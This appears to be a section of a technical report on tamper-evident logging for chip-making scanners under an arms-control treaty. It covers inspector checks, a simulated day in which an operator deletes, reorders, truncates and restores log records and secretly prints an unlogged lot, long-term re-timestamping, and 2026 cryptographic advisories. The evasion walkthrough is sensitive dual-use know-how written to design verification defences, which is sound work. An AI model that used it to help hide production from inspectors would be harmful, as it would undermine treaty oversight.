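The inspector needs the submitted log, the registered public key, the last log head from the previous day, the heads that the governments received, the list of challenges and a fresh signed reading from the unit. The checks are:

1. **Signatures.** Verify every signature with the registered key.
2. **Numbers.** Confirm that the record numbers rise by one, in the order submitted.
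3. **Chain.** Recompute each hash and compare it with the one in the next record, beginning with the previous day's log head.
4. **Epochs.** Confirm that each epoch has one final block, that its count matches the records present, and that their times fall within the epoch.
5. **Hardware counter.** Confirm that it rose by exactly one at each final block and each start, and that the last value matches the fresh reading.
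6. **Outside heads.** Compare each final block's hash with the head that the governments received for that epoch.
7. **Challenges.** Find every nonce in the log, with the same answer that the unit gave at the time.
8. **Field total.** Confirm that the total rises by the number of fields in each record, and that the last total matches the fresh reading.

### One simulated day

The test uses the example scanner's first day, with the hardware counter at zero at midnight. The scanner runs at full speed except between 08:00 and 08:15, when the log shows it idle. The operator does five things:

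- He deletes record 26 from the log.
- He swaps records 127 and 128.
- At 08:02 he disconnects the logging unit from the scanner, stops the separate field counter and prints a lot of 25 wafers.
- He copies the unit's storage at 12:00 and restores the copy at 13:00. This erases 200 exposure records, and he blames a power cut.
- He cuts off everything after 22:00, another 400 records, and says the unit broke down.

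The scanner exposed 4,775 wafers, but the submitted log contains only 4,149 exposure records. The inspector sent challenges at 08:05 and 12:40 and took a fresh reading just after midnight. The checks give these results:

| Check | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. Signatures | No fault |
| 2. Numbers | 26 is missing; 128 comes before 127 |
| 3. Chain | Breaks at record 27, and at records 128, 127 and 129 |
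| 4. Epochs | Epoch 1 declares 50 exposures but has 49; no final blocks for epochs 49–52 or 89–96 |
| 5. Hardware counter | Goes from 48 to 53 at the 13:00 start; the log ends at 89, but the unit now reports 97 |
| 6. Outside heads | The governments hold heads for all 12 missing epochs |
| 7. Challenges | 08:05 answer present; 12:40 answer missing |
| 8. Field total | Rises by 200 at record 27; out of order at records 128 and 127; 20,000 fields unexplained at 13:00 and 40,000 after 22:00 |
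| Any check, for the unlogged lot | No fault |

Check 1 finds nothing because every record left in the log is genuine. Check 4 shows that 12 epochs are missing, which a power cut and a breakdown could explain, but the counter rules out the power cut. A unit without power can't close an epoch, so the restart alone would have raised the counter from 48 to 49, and it rose to 53. The governments would have noticed the problem at 13:15, when the unit sent a head that did not extend the one from 13:00.

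The inspector can therefore add 601 passes to the operator's total, one for record 26 and 50 for each missing epoch. The swapped pair adds no passes, because sorting the records restores their order.

The remaining 25 wafers leave no trace. For the 15 minutes after 08:00, the log has a valid final block with zero exposures, the counter is at the expected 33, and the head reached the governments on time. The unit answered the 08:05 challenge correctly while the secret lot was in the scanner. Only check 8 could have caught this lot, because a working field counter would have shown 2,500 extra fields.

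*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a comparable test on real software. Its designers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the final event. Adding a hash tree for each period exposed those two as well, but the designers detected a second, internally consistent version of the log only when they compared it with published roots. There were no false alarms. The tampering tests were single runs on artificial data, so they mainly show that the software behaves as the mathematics predicts. The designers state that completeness is not one of their goals.

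### What each check depends on

| Forgery | Check that detects it | Trust required | Remaining window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, deleted or reordered record | 1, 2, 3 | The signing key is still secret, or an outside head already covers the record | None once the unit has signed a later record |
| Truncated tail | 4, 5, 6 | The hardware counter or the outside holders | Up to 50 wafer records |
| Backdated record | 4, 6 | The holders' clocks and the public random numbers | About 15 minutes for the time of signing; no firm limit for the time of exposure |
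| Replayed log | 7 | The signing key is still secret | The time allowed for an answer: one minute, or three wafers |
| Restored backup | 5, 6, 7 | The hardware counter or the outside holders | Up to 50 wafer records per restart |
| Split view | 6 | No more than two of the five governments are dishonest, with four cosignatures required | Until the next head, at most 15 minutes |
| Records forged with a stolen key | 6, for epochs before the theft | The outside holders | Everything after the theft |
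| Wafer exposed with no record | 8 | The field counter is running and accurate | All of the scanner's idle time if the operator can stop the counter |

An operator can use the 50-record window for truncation and restored backups only by cutting the unit's power, which leaves a start record in the log. Hiding 12,000 passes this way would therefore take at least 240 restarts.

### Keeping old records credible

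A dispute about a scanner may concern records that are decades old, and signature algorithms may not stay secure that long. Once anyone can forge a signature, an inspector can't distinguish a genuine 2026 record from a later forgery without proof that the record existed before forgery became possible.

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, set out a standard method, usually known as RFC 4998, for data that must stay credible for 30 years or more. An archive gets a timestamp on the data and, before that timestamp's cryptography weakens, gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. There are two forms of renewal:

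- *Timestamp renewal* is enough when the timestamp's signature algorithm is weakening. The archive hashes the old timestamp and has the hash timestamped again. It doesn't need the original records.
- *Hash-tree renewal* is necessary when the hash function that links the data to the timestamp is weakening. The archive has to hash the original records again with a new function.

In hash-tree renewal, each record *d* and the sequence *A* of its earlier timestamps give a new leaf,

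leaf = *H*(*H*(*d*), *H*(*A*)),

where *H* is the new hash function. The archive builds a tree from these leaves and has its root timestamped.

Record 26 might have this history, with invented dates:

| Year | Event | Archive's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The unit signs record 26 | Gets timestamp T1 on the epoch's log head |
| 2034 | T1's signature algorithm begins to weaken | Gets T2, which covers T1 |
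| 2048 | SHA-256 begins to weaken | Gets T3, which covers the record, T1 and T2, with a new hash function |

An inspector in 2056 would confirm that T1 covers the record, that T1 was still secure when the archive got T2, that T2 and SHA-256 were still secure when it got T3, and that T3 is still secure. If the archive had missed the 2034 renewal and got T2 only after T1's algorithm failed, a forger could have made both the record and T1 in the meantime.

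Renewal takes little work. The archive can put a whole year's 35,040 timestamps in one tree and get a single new timestamp for them. Hash-tree renewal after 20 years would require reading about 35 million exposure records and their signatures, roughly 134 GB, which an ordinary computer could do in a few hours. Software exists for both forms of renewal, for example in the open-source library documented in Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

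An archive can't rehash the withheld record bodies because it can't read them, and an operator who rehashed them might substitute different contents once the old hash function had failed. The unit should therefore compute every hash with two unrelated functions from the beginning, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256. The second hash of each body would add only about 150 kB a day.

Gondrom and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for timestamps. An archive should keep at least two separate sets, made with different hash functions and issued by authorities that use different signature algorithms, because a weakness in an algorithm may exist for some time before the public learns of it.

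The heads that governments already hold also protect old records. A government that stored a head in 2026 can compare it with the log in 2056 without relying on any signature. A broken signature algorithm would therefore do less damage to the scanner's history than a broken hash function, but it would undermine new records and challenges immediately.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

US agencies warned of a weakness of this kind on 2 December 2026. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the algorithms.

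The National Security Agency (NSA) also published guidance in which it asked owners of classified and military systems to look for several older algorithms and move to post-quantum ones. The older algorithms include most elliptic-curve signatures, such as those using P-256, a 256-bit curve common in web certificates and security chips. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred larger curves and 3,072-bit RSA, an older type of signature, in earlier guidance.

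Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes two facts that support Valsorda's reading. The NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, although it is usually estimated to be weaker than P-256. Chrome is also withdrawing trust from P-256 certificates that can issue other certificates, while keeping the 2,048-bit RSA equivalents. These facts are fairly strong circumstantial evidence, but they don't show what resources an attack on P-256 would require.

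For a scanner log, such an attack would be worse than an ordinary key theft, because the operator could calculate the unit's private key from its public key without touching the unit, and the seals and tamper sensors would not detect it. He could then answer challenges from a laptop, using any counter value he liked. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, and reasons that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on disk if breaking the weak key costs more than extracting it. This reasoning does not apply to a treaty, where the operator may be a state that can afford either attack and would pay extra for the one that leaves no trace.

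On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of structured-lattice problem that ML-DSA relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is far from practical. It would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component, which ML-DSA keeps fixed, but CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

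On 3 December the US standards institute, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement names no weakened algorithm and does not seem to address the private disclosures. NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms, only weeks after it published its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

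A new unit should now use a post-quantum signature from its first record. Before these announcements, a designer could reasonably have started a scanner log with P-256 and planned to change later. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which for ML-DSA means signatures of 4,627 bytes. Signing every wafer record would then take 22.2 MB a day instead of 15.9 MB, still a trivial amount of data. Anyone with a log signed with P-256 should have it timestamped again immediately with a post-quantum signature.

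Relying on one new algorithm would also be unwise. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model took two test public keys for HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and recovered keys equivalent to their signing keys in a few hours on one server. HAWK had not become a standard, and no deployed system used it. CIRG encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. A scanner's logging unit could sign each final block with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a standard whose security depends only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. At the highest security level, compact SLH-DSA signatures are 29,792 bytes long, so 96 a day would take up 2.9 MB.

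Some other hash-based signatures are less suitable because they use a series of one-time keys. Restoring a backup could make the unit reuse one of these keys, which might let the operator forge signatures.

The unit must also be able to change algorithms while the scanner is in service. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes this as replacing algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, without interrupting operations. In a planned change, the unit would sign its new public key with the old private key. If the old algorithm has already failed, that signature doesn't prove that the new key belongs to the unit, so an inspector has to register the key in person.

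### Fitting the unit to an older scanner

An older scanner may offer only the event reports it sends to the plant's host computer, and the operator can switch off or imitate those reports. A retrofitted unit therefore needs its own sensor, for example on the trigger for the scanner's light source. The manufacturer would probably have to install the sensor. Immersion scanners need maintenance about every six months, so fitting a whole fleet during that maintenance would take at least half a year.

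The security chips already inside older machines are a poor basis for the log. Garrett reports that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He notes that RSA signing is much slower, but it is fast enough for a scanner's log. As a stopgap, the unit could sign each record with RSA in the TPM and again with ML-DSA in software. The software key is easier to steal and the RSA key is mathematically weaker, but an operator would need both to forge a record. The inspector should set a date for replacing the chip, because the hardware key's security depends on 2,048-bit RSA.

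### Starting a log on a used machine

Most scanners covered by an agreement would already have run for years without such a log. At full production, three unrecorded years could include 5.3 million wafer passes. A signature made today cannot show what happened in that time, so the log needs a clearly marked beginning.

The inspector could start it in one visit:

1. Install and seal the unit and the field counter, and register the unit's public key.
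2. Have the unit sign an opening record with the scanner's serial number, the starting field total, a fresh nonce and a public random number.
3. Have the operator hand over whatever older records exist, and put their hash in the opening record.
4. Count the plant's unfinished wafers and note how many passes each has had.
5. Print a test wafer with a random number of fields and confirm that the unit logs it.
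6. Send the first log head to the outside holders before leaving.

Hashing the old records stops the operator from changing them undetected later, though it does not make them true. The inspector can then compare them with evidence from others, such as the manufacturer's service reports and telemetry, which a false history would also have to match.

The inspector needs a count of unfinished wafers because they contain exposures from before the log began. Suppose the plant starts 60 wafers a day, and each takes 80 days and 80 passes through the scanner to finish. On the first day of logging, the plant would hold about 4,800 unfinished wafers with an average of 40 passes already done, or 192,000 unlogged passes. Without a count, an operator could overstate the number of unfinished wafers and use the difference to explain chips he later printed in secret. For the same reason, the inspector should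 list finished wafers and chips still in storage.
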